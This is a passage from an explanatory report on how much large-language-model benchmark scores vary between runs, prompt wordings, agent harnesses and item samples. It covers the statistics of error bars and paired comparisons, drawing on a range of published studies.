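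On a commercial service, the order of addition changes mainly because of other people's traffic. The server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and its chips divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers used the same order of addition for all batch sizes, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

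Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the choice only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding barely changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

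Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect on test scores. They ran four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. The largest standard deviation was 9.15 percentage points, for one reasoning model on 30 problems from a mathematics contest. This figure, which others sometimes cite as a variation of "up to nine points", describes differences between hardware set-ups, not between repeated calls to one service. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, and a model with a 50% chance of solving each one would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, from chance alone. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic cut the standard deviation to zero on the 30 problems and to 0.12 points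 on the 500.

Engineers can remove most of this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Full 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues, and in a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab the fixed-order method took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, got the main layers of a model to produce identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips. They also found that some apparent differences between chips came from the prompt. The standard template for one model family inserts the day's date, so tests that ran past midnight used two different prompts. This alone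 made the answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts differ between chips.

### How a small difference grows

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so once two runs differ in one word, the model computes different probabilities for everything after it. In a long chain of reasoning, or a task in which an agent acts on the results of its earlier steps, the two runs may have very different outcomes.

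Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced how runs of the same prompt diverge in 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens about a fault in Django, a web framework, before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the fault. For one agent, the first difference appeared at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature zero, which is still very early in the run.

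Scores on the full set of 500 tasks also varied, with a gap of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs, depending on the model and harness. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation for any combination of the two.

Most differences in wording do no harm, however. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six older models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times. The final texts matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Success was related to differences in which tools an agent used and in what order, but had no detectable relation to differences in the details it gave those tools, such as search phrases. Where the sequence of tools was most consistent, agents completed 90% of attempts correctly, compared with 61% elsewhere. A tester who counts differing texts will therefore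 overestimate how much the scores vary.

### What 1, 5 and 20 runs establish

If an item's pass rate is p, the variance of one run is p(1 − p), which falls from a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at p = 0.9. The table applies this to a tester who runs one item several times. The last column gives the 95% interval for p when every run passes.

| Runs | Standard error if p = 0.5 | Standard error if p = 0.9 | Plausible p after passing every run |
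|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.03 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.83 to 1 |

A single pass rules out only pass rates close to zero. Five passes in a row are still compatible with a model that fails half the time, and 20 in a row with one that fails one time in six. The same applies in reverse to failures, so a model that has failed five times in a row may still have a pass rate as high as 0.52. Mixed results leave a wider range of possible pass rates, from 0.27 to 0.73 for 10 passes in 20 runs. To show that a model passes an item at least 99% of the time, a tester would need about 370 runs without a failure.

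Across many items, the run variance also depends on how the passes are distributed among them. If p is an item's pass rate and p̄ is the average over all items, the variance of one answer to a random item is p̄(1 − p̄). This is exactly the sum of the run variance, which is the average of p(1 − p) over the items, and the variance of p between items. For a given average, the run variance is therefore lower when pass rates vary more between items. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, the two leading agents solved about half of 20 tasks in each of three attempts. Their total variance was therefore about 0.25, and the variance between attempts at the same task was 0.125, so about half the variation in their results came from chance and the rest from differences between tasks.

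### Small differences between whole runs

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of instability by running every configuration 30 times. One part of the study compared ten reasoning strategies on a single small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, ranging from asking the question directly to searching through many lines of thought. The other part compared 12 models on the same direct prompts. Both parts used six sets of 50 to 109 items, including number puzzles, programming, science problems and sonnets.

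They then divided the variance of the item scores among its sources in a fixed order, starting with the task set, the system, the item and their combinations, followed by the repeat effect (which of the 30 runs a score belonged to) and the number of tokens used. The repeat effect explained 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. No factor in the design explained the remaining 24.8% and 26.7%, respectively.

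A repeat effect is a shift that a whole run shares, as when run 7 does better than run 8 across the full set of items. Chance on single items produces little of that, since lucky and unlucky answers offset each other. Suppose a model has even odds of getting each of 100 items right every time. The variance of one answer is 0.25, all of it from chance. The variance of a run's average is 0.25/100, or 0.0025, which is 1% as large. An analyst would attribute about 1% of the variation to runs and the other 99% to the residual. The small figures therefore do not mean that runs hardly differ, nor do the large ones mean that a quarter of the variation has some unknown cause.

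The residual in *ReasonBENCH* is probably mostly this item-level noise, because the analysis had already removed each system's average score on each item, leaving only the differences between attempts. Some of it may come from grading, since another language model marked the answers in one of the six sets. Potatmitis and colleagues leave the variance within single problems to future work, so the exact split is unknown.

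Although whole runs differ little, a single run can still rank two close competitors in the wrong order. On one task set, the best strategy outscored the next-best one in only 77% of paired runs. Comparing models item by item reduces this problem, as a later section explains. Scores were steadier with the larger of two models from the same family, but raising the reasoning effort increased the cost without making scores steadier.

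### Measurements on current models and agents

Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but current models also have steady overall scores and inconsistent results on individual items. On the programming tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the least consistent results of any model on individual tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points between runs, but the steadiest overall score, at ±0.4 points. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 business tasks in each of two successive rounds, although 30 tasks changed result between them. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five runs, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

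A steady average score is poor evidence that the model will succeed at a particular task again. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests agents on auditing, ran each task 8 times, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests them on business workflows, ran each task 20 times.

| Test | Model | Runs | Passed at least once | Average | Passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 87% | 69% | 44% |
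| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 76% | 44% | 13% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 79% | 67% | 48% |

If Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 69% chance on every auditing task, it would pass all eight runs on only 5% of them (0.69⁸). It actually did so on 44%, so many tasks must be close to certain for it, and chance matters mainly on the others. The split is visible in the business test, where Claude Opus 5 always passed 241 of the 507 tasks, never passed 106 and sometimes passed 160. It must have passed about 60% of its attempts at those 160, so the run variance over the whole test is at most 0.6 × 0.4 × 160/507, or 0.076, about a third of the variance of a single answer.

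The number of tasks on which a model's result changes between runs varies greatly with the model and the test. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks that require long sequences of calls to other software. Every model passed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share passed in all five runs ranged from 42% to 86%. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of the 50 computer-use tasks, and extra attempts raised its pass rate only from 87.2% to 88.0%.

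When a task's result varies between runs, selecting records by their outcome also introduces bias. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks from existing benchmark results. Where scores varied, repeat runs tended to score lower on tasks with a recorded pass and higher on tasks with a recorded failure. A single recorded success is more likely to come from a lucky run than an unlucky one, so the model's true pass rate on that task is probably lower than the recorded score.

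### Does temperature zero solve the problem?

On ordinary services, results can vary between runs even at temperature zero, though the variation may be small. Testers often run each item only once at this setting because they assume there is no run variance to measure. *ContractBench* (2026) tested 25 models at temperature zero and found that 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result in all three runs. With *MemCode* (2026), a memory system for agents, six repeats on an older model stayed within 0.84 points of one another over 1,540 questions. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero.

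A model can be uncertain even when a repeatable system returns identical answers every time. Messing points out that greedy decoding hides this uncertainty without removing it, because it returns one answer even when the probabilities are widely spread. For example, a model at temperature 1 might begin a problem with method A 55% of the time and method B 45% of the time. If only B works, its pass rate is 45%. At temperature zero it always chooses A and fails, so a tester would report a pass rate of zero with no variance between runs. If the percentages were reversed, the tester would report a perfect score.

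An agent's score at temperature zero is not a reliable estimate of its average score at other temperatures, because a tester cannot tell in advance whether the two will be close. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent repaired 31.4% of the software faults at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero, a gap about ten times the standard deviation between runs. But another agent scored 63.5% at its usual temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero.

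Temperature zero is the right setting when answers must be repeatable, as when an engineer checks whether a software change altered the output or an auditor has to replay a decision. It also suits a product that will itself run at temperature zero. For claims about what people will see at the usual settings, Yuan and colleagues recommend running the model several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars.

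With greedy decoding on a repeatable system, the run component of variance is zero. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, the choice between them can still determine whether the answer is right, and a trivial change to the prompt may reverse that choice. The variation then counts as an interaction between item and prompt. Repeating the run cannot reduce it, because every repeat produces the same output.

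## Variation from rewording the question

Rewording a prompt changes the tokens the model receives, so the answer can change even on a system that always gives the same response to the same prompt. Researchers have studied changes ranging from one misspelled word to a paragraph of added instructions. The table shows five kinds of change to the question "How many days are there from 3 March to 19 July?"

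| Kind of change | Example | Is it still the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | "How mnay days are there…" | Yes, unless the damage hits a number, a symbol or a word such as "not" |
| Answer format | "Reply with a number only." | Yes, but the scoring program may now accept or reject different answers |
| Paraphrase | "What is the number of days from…" | Yes, if it keeps the right answer and adds no requirement |
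| Added context | "You are an expert on calendars." | Usually for factual questions, less clearly for creative ones |
| Reasoning instructions | "Work through it month by month first." | Doubtful, so it is safer to report a separate result |

Kishore considers a paraphrase that adds a criterion to be a different test. Adding "counting both dates" to the example changes the right answer from 138 to 139, so a lower score might reflect the new question. Messing also treats reasoning instructions separately from paraphrases, because the instructions can change how the scoring program parses an answer, or even what the test measures.

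*Brittlebench* counts a rewording as valid if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. Three experts and a model judge applied this rule to the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. The judge found five failures in 2,400 examples (0.2%). Failures came from damage to critical words or symbols, as when splitting "greater than" obscures a comparison.

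*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether paraphrasing prompts changed models' behavior. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts without answering them, and two other models compared each rewrite with the original without seeing each other's verdicts. On the 262 prompts in the final comparison, four models showed no statistically reliable change in behavior. The prompts asked for choices, such as which matter to attend to first, so the result doesn't directly concern accuracy.

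A rewording can pass such a check and still be unlike anything most users would type. In *Brittlebench*'s default setting, each word has a 50% chance of a typo. A careful reader can still work out the question, but a model's score on such text is weak evidence of how it handles an ordinary message with one typo.

### The Brittlebench measurements

*Brittlebench*, which comes mainly from researchers at Meta, covers eight models. The two commercial models are Claude Opus 4.5, run at temperature zero, and GPT-5, run with its reasoning set to the minimum. The other six are open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks.

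The rewordings fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, and merged or split words. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. The last group consists of paraphrases written by another model, GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the models lost under the worst change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

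| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The study's headline figure, an average loss of up to about 21%, matches the padding result for Llama 3.1 8B. Each entry reports the worst change in its group, so the typical change caused a smaller loss. Paraphrasing caused almost no loss for most models, perhaps because a paraphrase written by a model tidies the language and makes the question easier to read.

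Typos still lower the accuracy of stronger models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, which is newer than either commercial model in *Brittlebench*. With reasoning mode on, simulated keyboard errors lowered its accuracy by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop of any frontier configuration in that study, although it scored almost the same on clean text with reasoning on or off. In *Brittlebench*, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step slightly reduced its average loss from word-level changes, from 2.8 points to 2.4. The two results conflict on whether reasoning protects a model, but in neither case did it come close to removing the loss.

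A single change to the prompt also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This includes cases where only two neighboring models swapped places, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means identical orders). Padding the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks changed the rankings more, with average correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. The comparison did not include the commercial models.

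To find out how much of the variation comes from wording, *Brittlebench* arranges each model's results on a benchmark in a grid of items and rewordings, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then splits the variance of the whole grid:

total variance = variance between the items' average scores + average variance within an item across its rewordings

An item that a model gets right under every rewording adds nothing to the second term. An item it gets right under three-quarters of them adds 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19, before averaging. The prompt share is the second term divided by the total. It was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

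Rewording can account for a large share of the variance even when it changes few answers. A model that is right 90% of the time has a total variance of 0.09. If a quarter of that comes from rewording, two randomly chosen wordings of the same question will give different results only about 4.5% of the time.

*Brittlebench* has only a single run per combination, so the second term also contains the run component σ²ᵣ, and the prompt share is an upper bound. The components in the invented four-item table would give a "prompt share" of 65%, although wording accounts for only 6% of the variance and chance for 59%.

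Real systems at temperature zero are much less random than in that table. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran four small models twice with identical greedy settings on 6,596 phrasings of 902 arithmetic problems, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed. Two runs with pass rate p differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the run variance, p(1 − p), is half the rate of change, or at most about 0.012. That would be about 5% of the total variance for a model that is right half the time, and 13% for one that is right 90% of the time. If the open-weight models in *Brittlebench* were about as repeatable, most of their prompt share does come from rewording. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, which may have added more noise.

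### Why another study found under 3%

Messing obtained a far smaller figure on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants, and all the prompt terms together explained 2.7% of the variance of the mean score. In a logistic model, they explained 6.1%. Rewording accounted for more than half of the variance in *Brittlebench*, which includes MMLU among its six multiple-choice benchmarks.

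The two studies admitted very different rewordings. Messing's variants had to leave the question itself unchanged, which rules out typos in half its words. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to it ran on until they hit the length limit, so Messing excluded it for breaking the rule on answer format. Including it and counting those unfinished responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

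They also decomposed different quantities. *Brittlebench*'s share is of the variance of one answer, while Messing's is of the variance of the mean score on a test with 200 questions and four variants. Most of the item-by-prompt interaction averages out in the mean, because the D-study formula divides it by 200 × 4, or 800, but divides the item component only by 200. If items and the interaction each made up half the variance of one answer, the interaction would make up only 20% of the variance of the mean.

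By contrast, the formula divides the prompt component, a wording's effect on every question, only by four, the number of variants. If the prompt component made up 1% of the variance of one answer and items made up 50%, the two would contribute equally to the variance of the mean. This is why one faulty instruction could dominate Messing's results, while thousands of scattered changes in *Brittlebench* may leave an average almost unchanged.

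Random variation between runs widens the gap further. Messing ran each combination eight times and could estimate this variation separately, whereas *Brittlebench* could not, so its prompt share includes it.

Messing's 2.7% reflects averaging over four wordings. With only one wording, as in most published benchmark scores, each prompt term would be four times as large, and together they would make up about 10% of the variance of the mean. This estimate is more useful for a clearly worded multiple-choice test, while *Brittlebench* is more relevant to someone who types carelessly, asks once and relies on the answer.

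### How much is an artifact of the test?

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known figure in this field, a maximum spread of 76 percentage points in accuracy from changing only a prompt's format, such as its spacing, separators and capital letters. In a test of 320 formats on 53 tasks, the median spread was 17 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6 points for GPT-3.5, although the largest spreads were 88 and 56 points.

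A spread is the gap between scores on the best and worst formats, so it tends to grow as testers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues expected that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. A variance component doesn't grow with the number of formats in this way, so it is a better basis for comparing studies.

The scoring methods of that period may have exaggerated the effect. For GPT-3.5, Sclar and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it began with the expected text. Another common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and treats the most probable one as the model's answer, even if the model would have written something else.

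Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that traditional rule-based scoring accounts for much of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier reports. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers both with the traditional rules and with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, an open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the traditional rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates was 0.30 with the traditional rules and 0.92 with the model judge.

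The cause was poor matching, since rankings were as steady with rules as with a model judge on a set of mathematics problems, where the rule-based scorer could recognize equivalent expressions.

This evidence is strong for average scores and weaker for individual questions. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. The template affected whether the answer was right for 27% of the questions, and for 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions. These changes mostly cancel out in an average, as the interaction does in Messing's data. Rankings on the science questions also remained unsteady, with their correlation for the same four open models rising from 0.15 to only 0.50.

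The scoring argument may also apply to part of *Brittlebench*. Its multiple-choice prompts required a letter. If padding made a small model write something else, the model would lose points even if it could answer the question correctly.

Unclear instructions can also make a model seem sensitive to wording. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. A minimal prompt might show a film review followed by a blank, without saying that the answer should be "positive" or "negative". On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 points across the clear ones. Average accuracy rose by just 3 points, so clear instructions mainly reduced the variation.

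Clear instructions did not always help. On a news-classification task, every model did worse with them, and in several cases the results also varied more. Adding two solved examples per category was the most reliable remedy. All the models were small (3 to 13 billion parameters), and the benefit was clearest in those trained to follow instructions, as nearly all public chatbots are.

Whether this kind of sensitivity is an artifact depends on which prompts the claim is meant to cover. Under Messing's rule, a prompt that never states the permitted answers is not a variant of one that does, so a claim about clear requests should exclude the difference between their results. A claim about what the public gets from a chatbot should include that difference, because people often type fragments that don't make clear what they want.

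### Prompts that ask for more

The largest prompt effects in creative work come from instructions that do more than reword the request. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and ran each 100 times per model. An automated system rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers also counted them.

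| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model × prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Runs of the same model and prompt | 11% | 34% |

Changing the prompt affected originality more than three times as much as rerunning the same prompt did, but rerunning affected the number of ideas eight times as much as changing the prompt. A tester who runs each prompt only once and gets a longer list from the new wording could easily mistake a lucky run for an effect of the wording.

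Four of the ten prompts made only minor changes: synonyms, a different order, a formatting rule and spelling mistakes. All four performed about as well as the basic prompt on originality. The gains came from prompts that told the model it was the most creative person on the planet, urged it to think across fields such as art and survival, or warned it against generic ideas. By Kishore's standard, the warning makes it a different test because it adds a criterion. The 36% therefore measures how far instructions can steer a model, and quoting it as the effect of paraphrasing would be wrong.

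The models also responded differently to the same steering. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the persona prompt and as low as eleventh with other prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second. The study used only one object, so its results include no item variance, and its percentages are not comparable with those from a test of many questions.

In other tasks, neither the model nor the prompt matters much. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate the quality of teaching from classroom transcripts, using several prompting strategies, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation in error. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so rewording the request could not have corrected most of them.

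### The harness as a prompt facet

Messing counts agent harnesses as prompt variants because a harness supplies most of what the model reads. A harness also determines which tools the model has and when it must stop, so replacing one changes more than the wording. The next section describes how counting harnesses this way affects the error bars on one agent leaderboard.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software tasks with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The paper compares such gaps with the 2 to 4 point differences between models that researchers often report as meaningful advances.

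Small comparisons can exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks, once each. Changing the harness moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. But run-to-run noise alone was about 0.133, or two tasks, and the authors did not treat the results as a test of any hypothesis.

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran every combination of five open-weight models and five harnesses three times on each of 107 medical tasks. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in average scores. On questions about long patient histories, the model Gemma4-26B scored 49% in the ZeroClaw harness and 77% in OpenAI's Codex. No harness was best for every model and kind of task.

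Harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how well they did on questions they all answered. Similarly, in Messing's fifth variant, unfinished responses would have looked like a lack of knowledge. A tester who reports the answer rate separately from accuracy on answered questions can tell whether a model lacks the ability or its harness failed to deliver an answer.

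Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found that the model matters much more than the harness. They tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in both a common harness and its developer's own. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451, about five times the gap of 0.087 between harnesses. But the models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest, and such a wide range makes any harness effect look small by comparison. The comparison also averages over all the benchmarks, which hides cases where a harness suits one model or task but not another.

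The choice of harness can affect how models rank. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two randomly chosen harnesses would agree on the ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimated agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because most of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses. The 95% interval for web browsing runs from near zero to 0.58. They also found an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between harnesses than between models. A new harness can therefore change which tasks an agent solves even if its average score stays the same.

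Some harness effects are mistakes. Early versions of *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 passed only 7 of 11 tests of rules with nested exceptions at low reasoning effort, and suggested that it needed more reasoning to handle them. When the authors repeated the tests and recorded every call, the model passed all 11. They concluded that the most likely cause was a harness error that had kept the low-effort setting from ever being run.

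## Which items were chosen

Suppose a model always passes 50 of the 100 items in a benchmark and always fails the other 50. It scores 50% every time, so the tester knows its performance on these items exactly. But if the items are a random sample from a larger population, a different 100 might easily have given 45% or 55%, since the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 points. In the terms of the NIST report by Keller and colleagues, the model's benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, but its generalized accuracy, over all similar questions, could be several points higher or lower.

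Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers the fixed set of items the right target for reporting results on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed collection such as an item bank. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts this target in fewer cases, such as a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Claims about what a model can do usually fit none of these cases, because they are about a general ability, such as programming, rather than performance on 100 particular exercises.

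The correct error bars depend on whether the target is benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (academic questions in several languages). The usual formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items. According to NIST, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences in item difficulty as error. Some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Logistic mixed models gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy.

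The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. A tester who balances easy and hard items by judgment may therefore get a different mix than intended.

### Why more runs cannot replace items

For one model and one wording, the error variance of the average is σ²ᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ᵣ/(nᵢnᵣ). More runs shrink only the second term. How much this helps depends on how the variance is split between the two components, and you can't determine that split from the average score. NIST's two sets of BIG-Bench Hard reasoning problems had about the same average but different splits.

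A model that scores 83% has a total variance of 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.141, per answer. The splits below are invented to illustrate what such a difference would mean for a 100-item test.

| Kind of task | Item component | Run component | Standard error, 1 run | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies mostly between questions | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.8 points | 3.4 points | 3.3 points |
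| Varies mostly between runs | 0.040 | 0.101 | 3.8 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured this limit on 99 programming problems from the practice website LeetCode, with 16 models, two prompts and five runs of each combination. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the 95% interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model that would gain most. On average, models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. The study used a temperature of 0.3, and reruns would probably help more at higher temperatures.

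Treating the 495 answers from five runs of 99 problems as independent gives the wrong interval, whether the result is meant to apply to new problems or only to the same 99. For the median model, items accounted for 74% of the variance of one answer. The error variance for new problems is therefore 1 + 4 × 0.74, or about four, times the pooled figure, so the pooled interval is about half as wide as it should be. For the same 99 problems, only the remaining 26% counts as error, so the pooled interval is about twice as wide as it should be.

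An interval based only on reruns leaves out item variance. With these proportions, it would be about four times too narrow for a claim about new problems, though it would be correct for a claim about the 99 problems in the test.

### The Terminal-Bench leaderboard

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 tasks that they carry out by typing commands to a computer. The error bars on its leaderboard treat the tasks as fixed and reflect only the spread of repeated attempts at each one. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses. When Messing ranked the models by their scores in one harness, the published error bars separated 4 of the 16 neighboring pairs, while Messing's wider error bars separated none.

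The wider intervals allow for other harnesses as well as other tasks. The model-by-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the drop from four pairs to none does not measure the effect of task choice alone. A claim about a single harness could leave out this interaction but would still need to allow for the choice of tasks.

Messing advises readers to treat intervals based on reruns, which are common, as lower bounds on the uncertainty. MLE-bench and PaperBench, two other tests of agents, report the error across repeated runs. In its system cards, OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem and notes that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

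The uncertainty from the choice of tasks can be large even for a high-scoring model. On the version 2.1 leaderboard, reproduced in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 87.4% ± 1.8 and Claude Fable 5 follows with 83.8% ± 2.3. If Astra always passed some of the 89 tasks and always failed the rest, the 95% interval for its score on similar new tasks would be about ± 6.9 points.

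That interval is right for estimating Astra's overall performance, but too wide for deciding whether Astra is better than Fable 5, because both were tested on the same tasks.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 items and model B passes 70 of the same 100. In one version of the results, B passes 12 items that A fails, and A passes 2 that B fails. In another version, those numbers are 30 and 20. Both versions give the same scores, but the first is much stronger evidence that B is better.

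Items on which the models agree do not help to choose between them. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and chance would typically produce a lead of about the square root of the number of disagreements. B's lead of 10 is 2.7 times that amount in the first version (10/√14) and 1.4 times in the second (10/√50). The conventional threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, so only the first lead is significant.

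Wang made paired comparisons of this kind for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Models with similar overall scores tended to pass and fail the same items, so most of the variation from difficulty canceled out. What remains is each model's relative error, which for a single wording consists of the model-by-item interaction σ²ₘᵢ and the run noise. If both models have components of the same size, the error variance of the difference is

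2(σ²ₘᵢ + σ²ᵣ/nᵣ)/nᵢ

Wang considers two models that each score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The last column shows the smallest difference between their scores that would count as significant.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run per item | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
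| Paired, one run per item | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The pattern follows from how pass rates vary across items. Wang found that a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, fits this variation well. In Wang's version, exactly half the variance of one answer comes from differences between items and half from differences between runs. Pairing removes most of the variance between items, and averaging removes the variance between runs, so either method alone divides the detectable difference by about √2, from 11 points to 8. Using both leaves little variance except the interaction.

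After pairing, most of the remaining noise usually came from runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half the standard error from runs. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth of the standard error from runs. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) found a similar balance for coding agents. Variation between runs made up 42% of the variation in outcomes, while specialization, a model's tendency to do better on some tasks than its general level predicts, made up 4.6%.

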